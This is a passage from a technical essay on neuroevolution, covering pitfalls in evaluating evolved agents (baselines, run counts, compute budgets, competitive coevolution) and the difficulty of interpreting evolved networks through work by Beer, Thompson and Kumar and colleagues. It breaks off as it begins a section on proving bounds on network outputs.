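One striking result involves logic gates, which turn two inputs of 0 or 1 into one output of 0 or 1. The search used eight gates, and the tests used four others, including AND and OR. The best agent was right 85.0% of the time during the search and 85.7% on the new gates. The agent appears to have learned how to learn a gate.

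An agent could score just as well with a much simpler strategy. Each question lasted one second, and the agent received a penalty signal while its answer was wrong, so it could guess and then switch if penalised. If half its guesses were wrong and switching took 0.3 seconds, it would be right 85% of the time on any gate. The gate also changed after four questions, one for each combination of inputs, so no question was repeated under the same gate and an agent that remembered its answers would have had little chance to use them.

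Roughly speaking, the best food-foraging agent was inclined to avoid the food, and the penalty signal pushed it towards eating instead. Good performance on new tasks is therefore evidence of learning only if an agent that learns nothing would fail them. For the gates, the experimenter could ask each question twice and score only the start of the second answer.

### Simple baselines

An experimenter has to compare a method with another to show that it is good, and the choice of comparison matters a great deal. Mania and colleagues looked for the simplest method that could solve a set of standard simulated walking tasks. Their random search is close to the evolution strategy described earlier. It tests mirrored pairs of perturbations, keeps only the best pairs, and divides the update by the standard deviation of the scores. The controller has no hidden units, so each output is a weighted sum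 of the inputs.

The table compares it with TRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that trained a neural network. It gives the average number of attempts each needed to reach a set score, using other researchers' figures for TRPO:

| Task | Random search, no hidden units | TRPO, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 1,973 | 10,000 |
| Half-cheetah, a running body with two legs | 1,707 | 4,250 |
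| Walker2d, another two-legged walker | 24,000 | 14,250 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 20,800 | 73,500 |

The random search won on three of the four tasks. It also taught the humanoid to run with at least 15 times less computation than the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues. So evolving a network that can walk in these simulations does not show that the task needed hidden units, let alone evolved wiring.

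The first generation of an evolutionary run is random, so it often provides a simple baseline. In NAGI's foraging and logic-gate tasks, good agents appeared within the first few generations, and scores did not improve over the hundreds of generations that followed. Selection added so little that most of the success on those tasks must have come from the design of the agents and the ease of the tasks.

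### How many runs a comparison needs

The averages in the table come from three runs per task, a common number in such papers at the time. Mania and colleagues later repeated their search with 100 different seeds. It succeeded in about 70% of runs on the other tasks, but in only 20% on Walker2d. All three of the original Walker2d runs had reached the required score, which has less than a 1% chance of happening with a 20% success rate. One likely reason is that the team had chosen the settings that worked best for those three seeds. Time limits may also matter, because some of the later failures would have succeeded if the search had continued.

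Small samples can also make equally good methods look different. Suppose two methods each succeed 70% of the time, and a researcher runs each three times. Their success counts will differ in 65% of such comparisons, and by at least two in 17%. Someone could easily publish a result of three successes to one as evidence that the first method is better.

The relevant sample size is the number of independent runs. All the agents in one run come from the same starting population, so testing many of them, or one of them many times, does not show how the next run would turn out. *Neuroevolution Arena* (Ge and Cheng, preprint, August 2026) is unusually clear about this difference.

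Ge and Cheng's simulated world is a grid of 10,000 squares, each of which can hold one cell. Every cell has its own neural network, and the cells compete for space and energy. Ge and Cheng compared three ways of adapting the networks. One used evolution alone, another evolved the first layer and trained the rest by rewards during each cell's life, and the third trained every layer by rewards. They tried each method with a small network of 12,480 weights and a wide one of 41,344, and ran each of the six combinations three times, for 50,000 generations per run.

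Each of the 18 runs supplied one saved controller, and these controllers went through 198 contests and survival tests. Despite the number of tests, each condition had only three independent runs. Suppose the quality of the saved controller varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10, and luck in each contest adds variation with the same standard deviation. With three runs and three contests each, the average for a condition has a typical error of 6.7. Unlimited contests would only reduce this to 5.8, while nine runs with one contest each would reduce it to 4.7.

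During training, small networks that evolved without reward learning had the lowest fitness, about 150,000, compared with 335,000 and 299,000 for the two kinds that learned. In the pairwise contests, however, they won 11 of their 15 comparisons, more than any other condition. This may reflect a real difference between training and competition, but three runs are too few to tell. Only 4 of the 15 pairs of conditions had the same winner in all three runs, and we would expect about four to do so if every result were a coin toss.

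The seeds also make it hard to explain differences between settings. Each pair of controllers met in three settings, each created by its own seed. All cells cooperated on contact in two of the settings and attacked in the third. If the third setting has a different winner, nobody can tell whether the attacking or the random layout of the grid caused it. Ge and Cheng recommend varying the rules of contact separately from the seed, which would require several seeds for each rule.

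The survival test could not distinguish the conditions. It removed 97% of 1,200 cells, leaving 36, and counted a population as recovered only if it reached 5,000 within 1,000 steps. No population did so in any of the 54 tests, which is unsurprising because the target was more than four times the original number. Ge and Cheng reported this as a failure to find a difference. They could have lowered the target after seeing the data, but choosing the target that gives the best result produces the same bias as choosing the luckiest agent.

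### What counts as an equal budget

Two methods can use the same number of fitness evaluations but very different amounts of computing time. This makes them especially awkward to compare when one keeps a population and the other trains a single network. In *NEVO-GSPT*, Farinati, Santos and colleagues (2026) evolved networks to predict numbers from tables of data, such as the strength of concrete from its ingredients. One kind of mutation adds a small side network that can change the prediction by no more than a fixed amount, and another removes a side network that an earlier mutation added.

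The program stores the output of every part, so after a mutation it calculates only the new part. A run of 100 generations with a population of 100 took an average of 14.58 seconds, while training one network by backpropagation for 100 passes through the data took 5.12 seconds. Farinati and colleagues stress that their method examined 100 candidates at a time, and that evaluating one candidate took about a fifth as long as the corresponding step of backpropagation.

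But evaluating a mutant shows whether one random change helped, while a step of backpropagation adjusts all the weights in a useful direction. Comparing the errors that the methods reach in the same time would be more informative. In 14.58 seconds, backpropagation could train nearly three networks from different starting points, and the experimenter could keep the one that did best on data reserved for that choice.

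NEVO-GSPT was among the most accurate methods on all four data sets, with 30 runs per method. That is a respectable number, but the budgets were not equal. Farinati and colleagues matched network sizes, but one rival evolutionary method ran for 1,000 generations and another for 100. They also chose their own method's settings separately for each data set, after looking at test errors on the same four sets. NEVO-GSPT worked best when backpropagation had already trained half of the starting population, so its success does not show that evolution can work without gradients.

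The speed also depends on the kind of task. Stored outputs remain useful when the network always receives the same data, but a mutation that changes how a robot steers also changes what it senses next, so the program would have to run the whole attempt again.

### When fitness depends on the opponent

In competitive evolution, agents earn fitness by beating other evolving agents. The opponents become harder to beat as the agents improve, so nobody has to design a series of harder tasks. But the scores are also much harder to interpret. If predators catch half the prey in both generation 100 and generation 1,000, both sides may have become far more skilled, or neither may have improved.

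Predators and prey that evolve against each other may repeat the same strategies instead of improving. Suppose most prey dodge to the left. Predators that lunge left will spread, which gives an advantage to prey that dodge right, and then to predators that lunge right. Soon dodging left works again. Each change improves results against current opponents, but after thousands of generations the agents may be no better than their ancestors. According to Simione and Nolfi (2019), such cycles were the most common outcome of competitive experiments, and none up to then had shown long-term progress against opponents in general.

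Another failure, called disengagement, occurs when one side becomes much too strong for the other. If every prey escapes from every predator, all the predators score zero, and selection cannot favor the slightly better ones. The predators then drift at random, although the prey's perfect scores look like success.

In 1995 Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a way to detect cycling. After a run, the experimenter tests the best agent of each generation against the best opponents from all earlier generations. An agent that beats recent opponents but loses to much older ones has lost a skill that its ancestors had. Even an agent that beats every opponent in its history might have weaknesses that none of them exploited, so the experimenter should also use opponents from independent runs.

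*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) used both kinds of test to compare four methods on simulated predator and prey robots. Each robot had a recurrent network with 25 internal units. The prey's wheels could turn slightly faster, to keep either side from reaching perfect or hopeless scores. Each method had ten runs of 75 billion simulated steps. The methods differed in how they chose opponents:

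- Archive picks opponents at random from the best agents of all earlier generations.
- Maxsolve* also uses an archive, but limits its size and removes agents that others consistently outperform.
- Archive* evolves ten populations that share one archive, which makes the opponents more varied.
- Generalist trains copies of some agents against a few opponents, then tests them against all 80 current opponents. A copy replaces an existing agent only if it does better in this wider test.

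Each run supplied one champion predator and one champion prey, and every predator then met every prey. A predator scores higher the sooner it touches the prey, and the prey's score is 1 minus the predator's:

| Method | Average predator score | Average prey score |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

Generalist beat each of the other methods by a statistically significant margin on both sides. All four methods made long-term progress, which earlier experiments had failed to show, but only Generalist improved in every phase of the run. The equal budgets and independent opponents rule out the most obvious errors, so this is good evidence for Generalist on this task. However, the researchers developed the method themselves, and they note that nobody has yet checked whether the result holds for other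 kinds of competition.

The winners could have a high average score against 40 opponents and still fail completely against one of them. One Generalist predator was generally effective, but when it met a prey that moved back and forth, it spun harmlessly on the spot.

### Measuring open-endedness

Competition might in principle drive open-ended evolution, but researchers would have trouble recognising it because they can't easily measure whether a process will go on forever, or whether its products are really new and more complex.

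No finite run can show that a process is endless. If the original POET experiment had ended after 15,000 rounds, its progress would have looked steady, but it levelled off soon afterwards.

The measured variety in behaviour depends on how the experimenter describes behaviour, as in novelty search. Complexity is also hard to measure, because networks can grow without getting better at anything.

In the 1990s Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed evolutionary activity statistics, which are intended to separate useful novelty from accidental novelty. The statistics measure how long each component, such as a gene, persists in the population. The experimenter compares this with a control in which selection is random. A gene that lasts much longer than genes in the control has probably been useful. In 2001 Alastair Channon reported that Geb, a simulated world of agents with evolving neural networks,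 passed a test of unbounded evolution based on these statistics.

Geb did not produce anything like general intelligence. Because the statistics do not depend on what a gene does, researchers can apply them to almost any system but cannot use them to tell whether agents are becoming more intelligent. A population could pass the test by continually finding new ways to fight, without gaining any ability useful outside the fight.

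### What simple tasks can show about intelligence

Researchers have tested small evolved networks mostly on tasks that take little computation to simulate, such as balancing poles, finding food and crossing mazes. Success at these tasks does not require much intelligence. For example, NAGI's best pole-balancing network had no hidden units. NAGI's designers had converted each measurement, such as the angle of the pole, into signals for three input units, and they concluded that the network only had to select the right inputs. Much of the solution was therefore in the design before evolution began.

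There are still good reasons to use simple tasks. In the 1990s Randall Beer proposed studying "minimally cognitive" behaviour, the simplest behaviour that raises questions that interest people who study minds. In one of his tasks, objects fall from above while an agent moves left and right below them. It has to catch circles and avoid diamonds, using only a few distance sensors and a very small recurrent network. The agent has to use its own movements to tell the two categories apart. Other versions required it to remember something it could no longer sense, or to attend to one object while another was falling.

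Beer chose tasks small enough that he could analyse completely how an agent solved them. Such a task need not be a step towards human intelligence. His agents could categorise objects with only a handful of units, which is evidence against any theory that categorising needs a large brain or explicit symbols. This result does not show that adding more units and more evolution would eventually produce an agent that can do arithmetic.

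Pontes-Filho and colleagues argue that the search for general intelligence should begin at the level of a worm, because even a worm adapts to unfamiliar conditions and learns in ways that artificial systems cannot match. Natural evolution did begin with simple nervous systems, but in a rich world where a small improvement in learning could help an animal in many ways. A task with two colours of food has room for only a few improvements.

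Simple tasks also allow better experiments. Mania and colleagues' method was fast enough to test with 100 random seeds, which revealed a weakness that didn't show up with three. A simple example can also refute a general claim. The hard maze was enough to show that selecting agents for closeness to a goal can work worse than ignoring the goal.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that a rising score on a fixed task is a poor measure of progress towards intelligence, because a designer can raise it by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge and experience. If two systems start with the same knowledge, one that learns an unfamiliar game in ten attempts shows more intelligence than one that needs ten million to reach the same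 level.

Whether an evolved agent meets Chollet's definition of intelligence depends on where the learning happened. If a network can balance a pole from birth, the evolutionary search acquired that skill over thousands of fitness evaluations, and the agent itself has learned nothing. To meet the definition, the agent would have to learn unfamiliar tasks quickly during its own lifetime. NAGI aims for this by starting each agent's life with random weights, but a good score on its logic-gate test could reflect either rapid learning or a quick reaction to a penalty.

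A convincing test would start by freezing the genotype. Somebody other than the designer would choose a varied set of tasks, different in kind from those used in the search, and allow the agent only a few attempts at each. The agent would need to outperform both a simple learning method and an agent that reacts to feedback without remembering anything. Several independent runs of the search would have to produce agents that passed. The Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition, came close to this for simulated agents with bodies. The organizers borrowed problems from research on animals, such as finding food behind a barrier, and hid the test problems from the entrants.

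Chollet's own test was the first version of ARC-AGI, the coloured-grid puzzles on which the Tiny Recursive Model scored about 45%. Nobody seems to have published a competitive score for a small evolved network. The nearest result is probably from CompressARC, presented by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu in 2025. It has about 76,000 weights and solved about 20% of the public evaluation puzzles with no training beforehand. However, it learned each puzzle by gradient descent, and its structure was carefully designed to suit grids and colours.

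The size of ARC-AGI puzzles is an obstacle for small networks. A grid can have 30 rows, 30 columns and 10 colours. A network with a separate input for each colour in each square needs 9,000 inputs, so 10,000 connections would allow barely one per input. A small network would have to process the grid piece by piece or use the same weights in every square. Failure might then reflect poor presentation of the puzzle as much as a lack of intelligence, which is a fair objection to using ARC-AGI as the only test.

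Researchers could learn more from simple tasks if they measured how fast the number of fitness evaluations grows as the tasks get harder. In the pole-balancing experiments with NEAT, removing the speed sensors made the search take about nine times as many evaluations. One comparison cannot establish a trend, but if each of ten steps in difficulty multiplied the number of evaluations by nine, the last task would need about 3.5 billion times as many as the first.

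## Why an evolved network is hard to understand

The score of NAGI's logic-gate agent doesn't show whether the agent learned each gate or merely reacted to the penalty signal. Looking inside the network might settle the question, if anyone can understand what they find.

### Weights, predictions and explanations

The experimenter can print every weight in an artificial network and record the activity of every unit, and a computer can use those weights to calculate the output for any input. But a person who has read 10,000 weights still can't explain from them why a robot turns left.

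Predicting behaviour does not require an explanation either. Someone who has watched the robot for an hour can predict that it will turn towards the lamp without knowing anything about its network. An interpretation must also let a researcher predict the effect of altering the network. Watching is not enough for that, because two networks can behave identically until someone intervenes, for example by damaging them. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes this point more formally.

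Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, but might still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer aims to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every step.

Biologists face a similar problem with the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which usually has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of its nervous system, with several thousand connections traced from electron microscope images of thin slices. Forty years later, nobody can predict the worm's behaviour from the map alone. It shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another, and often not whether the effect is to excite or to inhibit. Neurons also release chemicals that reach other neurons without any direct connection. In 2023 Francesco Randi and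 colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses differed from predictions based on the wiring.

Someone studying an evolved network knows all its connection weights, which are missing from the worm's map. The worm is therefore good evidence that wiring alone explains little, but weaker evidence that a small network would remain hard to understand if its weights were also known.

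### A circuit without a plan

An engineer's design normally comes with a plan that gives each part a purpose, but an evolved design does not. The best-known demonstration is an evolved electronic circuit rather than a neural network.

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit on a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by loading a string of bits. He used a 10-by-10 corner of the chip and encoded each candidate circuit in 1,800 bits. The circuit had to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000 by giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. Thompson loaded each candidate onto the real chip, played it bursts of both tones, and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones.

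A designer would usually include a clock, a regular pulse that synchronizes the cells and can be used to count time, but Thompson left it out. The cells react within nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, over 100,000 times longer. Even so, after two to three weeks and a few thousand generations, the circuit separated the tones almost perfectly.

To find the working parts, Thompson held cells at a constant value and left them fixed if this made no difference to the circuit's performance. He could fix about two-thirds of the cells. A few of the rest had no connected path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse. They must have affected their neighbours in some other way, perhaps through the power supply. The circuit also did slightly worse when he loaded the same bits into another part of the same chip, and it was reliable only over a temperature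 range of about ten degrees, roughly the range it was exposed to during evolution.

In a longer analysis published in 1999, Thompson and Paul Layzell found that the circuit reached its answer within about 200 nanoseconds of the end of each input pulse. A pulse lasts 500 microseconds in the slow tone and 50 in the fast one, so something in the chip had to time the pulse. But they could not detect anything changing while the pulse lasted. They explained much of the circuit's activity but could not identify what timed the pulses.

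This is an extreme case, because Thompson had removed the usual restrictions to see what evolution would do without them. In a simulated neural network, one unit can affect another only through the connections and the surrounding world, so a disconnected unit can't have a mysterious influence. But the network's weights come from the same kind of search, which keeps whatever works and leaves no record of why it works.

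### Four difficulties in one small agent

Other difficulties appear in one of Beer's agents that catch falling circles and avoid diamonds. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003) describes its network, which has 14 units. Seven sensory units each measure distance along one ray, five interneurons connect to one another and to themselves, and two motor units push the agent left or right. The network has 70 connections but only about half as many independent weights, because its left and right halves mirror each other.

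The network is a continuous-time recurrent neural network, in which each unit's state changes smoothly according to this equation:

τᵢ × dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(sⱼ + θⱼ)) + Iᵢ

- *s*ᵢ is the state of unit *i*, and d*s*ᵢ/d*t* is how fast it is changing.
- τᵢ (the Greek letter tau) is its time constant. A large value makes the unit sluggish.
- *w*ⱼᵢ is the weight from unit *j* to unit *i*, and Σⱼ means adding up the effects of all units *j*.
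- θⱼ (theta) is a bias and *g*ⱼ a gain, which sets how sharply the unit responds.
- σ is the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
- *I*ᵢ is the input from the sensors, if there is any.

Loops make the effect of a weight depend on what happened earlier. Take one unit with a connection to itself of weight 8, a bias of −4, a gain of 1 and no input. Its state stops changing when *s* = 8σ(*s* − 4), which is true at about 0.17, 4 and 7.83. Any small disturbance moves the state away from the middle value, so in practice the unit rests at one of the other two, with an output of either 0.02 or 0.98. An input of 2, held for four time constants, moves it from the low state to the high one, where it stays after the input stops. Someone who knows the weight, the bias and the present input still can't tell what the unit's output is. Beer's agent has the same property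 on a larger scale, because interneurons that inhibit one another can settle into different patterns for an object in the same position.

A unit can also have several functions. While the agent caught a circle that started on its right, its interneurons became active in the order 11, 12, 9, 8, 11, 9, 12. The same units were active when it avoided diamonds. Interneuron 12 both drives the motor units and silences interneuron 9, and which effect matters depends on the moment. Beer found no circle detector or corner detector, and no single signal for the decision to catch or avoid.

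Much of the behaviour depends on the body and its surroundings. Beer held objects still at different heights above the agent. At a distance of 75 units, the agent correctly centred itself under a circle and moved away from a diamond. At 50 units, it did the reverse. This mistake never matters in a normal trial, because by the time the object is that close, the agent is already under the circle or well away from the diamond. So nobody can say which shape the network steers the agent towards without also saying where the object is and how the object and agent are moving.

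Finally, many different networks can get the same score. Some of the differences are trivial, such as the order in which a genotype lists the hidden units. In a feedforward network of tanh units, reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a hidden unit also leaves the output unchanged, because tanh(−*x*) = −tanh(*x*). A more serious problem is that two runs may produce different mechanisms. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a small circuit from a crustacean's stomach, and found that very different settings could produce almost the same rhythm. Seven of Beer's 14 evolutionary experiments with circles and diamonds produced agents averaging over 90%. He analysed only the best agent, and wrote that a comparison across many successful agents still had to be done for this task.

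### How Beer explained the agent

The best agent scored 99.83% on the 24 trials used in evolution and 97.08% on 10,000 trials with random starting positions. Beer began by studying it as a psychologist might study an animal. The agent first centred itself under an object, then moved back and forth beneath it, and finally stayed or moved away. Beer added and removed corners on the objects and found that the agent responded mainly to width. A circle was 30 units wide and a diamond about 42, and the agent usually caught objects narrower than about 33. It also caught many objects about 40 units wide, although they were nearly as wide as a diamond.

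Beer also swapped the object for the other shape partway through its fall. Until very late in the trial, the outcome depended on exactly when he made the swap, so he concluded that the agent did not decide at any single moment.

The mathematical analysis had three levels. It began with the whole system, whose 16 variables are the states of the 14 units and the two coordinates of the object. Beer plotted three of them at a time until he found a useful view. The 24 trials formed two bundles of paths, one for objects starting on the left and one for objects starting on the right. The bundles crossed each time the agent scanned the object. With a circle, they met for the fourth time directly above the agent and stayed there, which meant the agent caught the circle. Wider objects made the crossings happen earlier, so the bundles did not meet there and the agent moved away.

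The view also explained the odd catches. At a width of about 40, the bundles merged at their third crossing instead. If this explanation was right, even wider objects should produce further catches at the second crossing and then at the first. Beer tested diamonds up to 100 units wide and found both groups of catches, one at widths from about 47.7 to 54.5 and the other starting at about 59.

Next he separated the agent from its environment. For each possible position of the object, he calculated the speed at which the agent would eventually move if the object stayed there. The resulting map had regions where the agent would centre the object, avoid it or stand still. The agent scans because its units respond with a delay, which makes it overshoot the middle. It settles under a circle when it runs out of momentum in a region where it stands still, but a diamond has larger avoidance regions,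 which push the agent away before it can settle.

At the last level, Beer traced the map to particular connections. The standstill region exists because inhibition outweighs excitation when at least the middle five sensory units are active. On the final scan of a circle, interneuron 12 becomes active and silences interneuron 9, which had been keeping the scan going. This implied that cutting the connection from 12 to 9 at that moment should make the agent overshoot and avoid the circle, which is what happened when Beer made the cut in the simulation.

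This counts as an interpretation by the definition used here, because it correctly predicted the effects of a new kind of object and of a precisely timed injury. In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, a commentary on the paper, Clark calls it a "tour de force" and a concrete example of what this kind of analysis can realistically achieve.

The analysis also took a lot of work. Evolution produced the agent in 80 generations. Beer's explanation of it fills 35 journal pages, and he first presented parts of it in 1996, seven years before the full paper appeared. He still could not visualise all 16 dimensions together. A network with 10,000 connections has over 140 times as many as this one. Nobody knows how quickly the work grows with size, but repeating Beer's analysis by hand for a network that large looks hopeless.

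### Lesions, credit and information

A quicker method is to disable one part, which biologists call a lesion, and measure how much performance falls. Interneuron 10 in Beer's agent looked unimportant because it was nearly always off. Removing it barely changed the score for avoiding diamonds, from 99.38% to 99.18%, but lowered the score for catching circles from 95.08% to 88.77%. The circle score fell because the interneuron had a small but crucial effect at one point in the behaviour, which the lesion alone did not reveal.

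Single lesions can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a network has two important units, A and B. In one version of the network either unit can do the whole job, and in another the job needs both:

| Working units | Score if either is enough | Score if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 20 |
| A only | 100 | 20 |
| B only | 100 | 20 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

Suppose 80 points of a network's score depend on a job that involves units A and B. If either unit is enough, disabling just one doesn't change the score, so someone using single lesions would conclude that both are useless, even though disabling them together lowers the score by 80 points. If the job needs both, disabling either one lowers the score by 80 points, so the two units seem to contribute 160 points between them when the job is worth only 80.

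In 2004 Alon Keinan, Eytan Ruppin and colleagues proposed a remedy based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. Start with every unit disabled, restore the units one by one, and credit each with the change in score when it returns. Then average over all possible orders:

credit of unit *i* = average over all orders of [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

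Here *S* is the set of units restored before *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the network's score with only those units working. If either unit alone is enough, A gets 80 points when it is restored first and none when it is restored second, for an average of 40. B also gets 40, so the credits add up to the full 80 points.

If the job needs both units, whichever returns second gets the 80 points, so each again averages 40. The Shapley value therefore divides the credit sensibly, but it is the same whether the units back each other up or have to work together. Keinan and colleagues also measured interactions, by taking what one unit contributes when another is working and subtracting what it contributes when the other is disabled. For A and B, the difference is −80 if either is enough and +80 if the job needs both.

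A network with 14 units has 16,384 combinations of working and disabled units, and one with 30 has over a billion, so for larger networks the method can only test a sample of them. Keinan and colleagues used it on evolved agents that searched for food. The method can show which units are important, but the researcher still has to find out how they work. The result also depends on how the units are disabled, since forcing a unit's output to zero may put the rest of a recurrent network in a state it never normally enters.

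Mutual information, a measure from information theory, offers another way to find out how a unit's activity relates to the task. It measures, in bits, how much you can learn about one quantity from another. Suppose an object is equally likely to be large or small. If a unit is active for 90% of large objects and 10% of small ones, its activity provides about 0.53 of the one bit needed to know the size.

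In 2015 Beer and Paul Williams used such measures on an evolved agent that had to compare the sizes of two objects it saw one after the other. They followed information about the sizes as it entered the network and combined into a decision, then analysed the same agent with the kind of mathematics Beer had used before. The information measures showed when the network's activity reflected each size, and the other analysis showed how that activity turned into movement. Information measures alone are easy to overinterpret, because a unit's activity may reflect an object's size without affecting the agent's behaviour, and researchers have to disturb the unit to find out whether it does.

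### Whether evolution is to blame

An ordinary fitness function does not reward tidy networks. Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson tested one possible consequence, a lack of modularity, in a 2013 paper on the evolutionary origins of modularity. A network is modular if its units form groups with many connections inside each group and few between them.

The usual measure of modularity is the share of connections that fall inside groups minus the share expected if the connections were random. Suppose a network has two equal groups and 12 connections, ten inside the groups and two between them. About half would fall inside by chance, so modularity is 10/12 − 1/2, or about 0.33. If only six fall inside, modularity is zero.

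Clune and colleagues used the eight-pixel task that later served as a test of MAP-Elites, in which a network has to find an object in each half of the image. They selected some populations for performance alone and others for both performance and shorter connections. Networks in the second group became much more modular, and many had separate parts for the left and right halves. They also adapted faster to new tasks. Selecting for fewer connections instead of shorter ones had a similar effect.

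Some of the tangle in evolved networks arises because experimenters don't penalize connections, whereas in biology nerves use energy and space. However, unlike many tasks, this one divides naturally into two halves. A modular network gives researchers smaller pieces to analyse, but they still have to explain each one.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared evolved networks with networks trained by gradient descent. The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. *Interactive Neuroevolution*, a chapter of the textbook by Risi, Tang and colleagues, explains that users selected the images they liked as parents of the next generation. They could also publish a picture for others to continue from. Each picture came from a compositional pattern-producing network that gave every point a colour, and NEAT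 mutated these networks.

These networks are unusually easy to inspect. Their only inputs are positions in the picture, so a researcher can draw the activity of any hidden unit as a picture too. Kumar and colleagues focused on a network that draws a skull. They rewrote it in an equivalent form with regular layers, then used gradient descent to train a second network of the same form, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. The two networks' pictures look the same.

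The two networks were very different inside. In the evolved network, activity was left-right symmetrical from the early layers onward, and particular units corresponded to features such as the eyes or the mouth. In the trained copy, activity was an irregular patchwork that did not become symmetrical until the final layer. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the mouth or make one eye wink, whereas changing one in the copy distorted the skull in meaningless ways.

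Kumar and colleagues call the copy's internal structure a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because separate parts of the network do what one part could do, such as drawing both sides of the face, and entangled because changing one feature also disturbs unrelated ones. They call the opposite a "unified factored representation".

The comparison doesn't show that evolution in general produces cleaner networks than gradient descent, because the skull's ancestors differed from the copy in at least three ways: people selected them, they started small and grew, and nobody had set out to breed a skull. Symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36, long before the picture looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited it.

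Other evidence suggests the lack of a fixed objective mattered. In 2011 Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks automatically towards existing Picbreeder images. Kumar and colleagues report that these networks had many more units and connections than the originals. According to *Interactive Neuroevolution*, when a network has been evolved towards a fixed objective, a mutation to one gene often changes either nothing or many parts of the picture. An ordinary fitness function is a fixed objective, so the networks of most evolved agents are probably more like the tangled copy of the skull than the tidy original.

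The evidence is also narrow. It comes from a few small pictures, and people probably preferred symmetrical ones when they chose what to breed. Whether a change to a skull is "meaningful" is also a human judgment. Kumar and colleagues chose which examples to print, though they published the full set. They also tested whether the copy would look more orderly if they examined combinations of units instead of single ones, or changed the weights in random directions. It still looked disordered.

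They suspect that large language models have the same fault, but they can't inspect those models in the same way. Their evidence is uneven behaviour. For example, GPT-3 added up pencils and pens correctly but got chickens and ducks wrong. GPT-4 got both right, which might mean that it had one general method for adding, or only that it had seen more examples of each kind.

### Replies and follow-up work

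Even when a network's output is right, its internal structure can affect what it forgets during retraining. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this by retraining networks on part of a task and checking whether they forgot the rest. One of their examples is the function *y* = |*x*|, whose graph is a symmetrical V. They built networks by hand in which one weight set the slope of both arms. If such a network is retrained on the right arm alone, to a slope of 1.2 and then back to 1, the left arm should change with it and return to where it started. In a network whose weights entangle the two sides, the same retraining can leave the left arm damaged even after the right arm's slope is back to 1.

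Networks with the cleaner structure forgot substantially less, both on this function and on pictures from Picbreeder. They did badly when the new pattern broke their symmetry or was too far from the old one. Training new networks to imitate the cleaner internal structure also reduced forgetting, which makes it more likely that the structure itself reduces forgetting.

Another reply is that gradient descent can produce orderly networks with some help. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network to do a task and a second to compress and reconstruct the first one's activity. They rewarded the first network for doing its task and for keeping its activity easy to compress. On a Picbreeder butterfly, the resulting units were visibly more regular than those of a copy trained in the ordinary way.

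They also tried the method on a language-model-style network learning division in a number system that wraps around at 97. Such networks can memorise their practice problems quickly but begin to solve new ones only much later. With the extra reward, the typical network began solving new problems after about one-twelfth as many training steps as with only weight decay, a standard method that keeps weights small. That figure is for the fastest of several versions, each run eight times, and it excludes the work of training the second network.

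Lehman and Stanley co-wrote all three papers, so the follow-up results are not independent confirmation. Sheppard and colleagues mention other work from 2026 that measures how smooth the activity of picture-drawing networks is, or how their structure changes with depth and the number of connections. Another project recreated the Picbreeder site with AI agents choosing the pictures. That project could help show whether human taste was essential if someone compared the internal structure of the resulting networks.

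### Which difficulties belong to evolution

The trained skull network has no designer's plan and no loops, and its weights did not come from evolutionary search, yet its structure is harder to follow than the evolved original's. Learned networks in general therefore share three problems: they have no plan, their parts do several jobs, and many different networks reach the same score. Evolution towards a fixed score has these problems too but is not their source, and penalizing connections can reduce some of them.

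Recurrence makes a network's behavior depend on its past activity. The self-connected unit with two resting states would behave the same way if an engineer had chosen its weight by hand. A feedforward network with fixed weights has no such memory, but an agent that uses one can still be hard to explain because its movements change what it senses next.

Evolution adds to the difficulty mostly because it can use abrupt switches, growing wiring, faults in a simulator or the physics of one particular chip, including effects that nobody has written into an equation. If an experimenter restricts it to fixed wiring and smooth units in a well-understood simulation, most of that extra difficulty disappears. Saved ancestors can also help, because a researcher can use them to find out when a feature first appeared and what it did then, as Kumar and colleagues did with the skull's symmetry.

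## What can be proved about an evolved network

It is possible to prove something about a network without understanding it. A verifier, a program that searches for such proofs, can divide the possible inputs into cases and check the arithmetic in each. *Marabou 2.0* (2024), a description of one verifier, reports proofs with over 1.46 million final cases. A separate checking program confirmed more than 99.99% of these cases and another solver confirmed the rest, but no person could read them as an explanation of the network.

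It is also possible to understand a network without proving how it will behave. Beer could explain how his agent told circles from diamonds, and he correctly predicted what would happen when he cut a connection. But he had not proved how well the agent would perform from every starting position, because a proof has to cover all of the infinitely many positions and his random trials covered only 10,000.

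### Bounding the output of a small network

The light-seeking robot doesn't always steer left when its left sensor reads brighter, but a weaker property is easy to prove. Suppose the left sensor reads between 0.8 and 1, and the right one between 0 and 0.3. Interval arithmetic replaces each single number with a range and works out the lowest and highest possible results:

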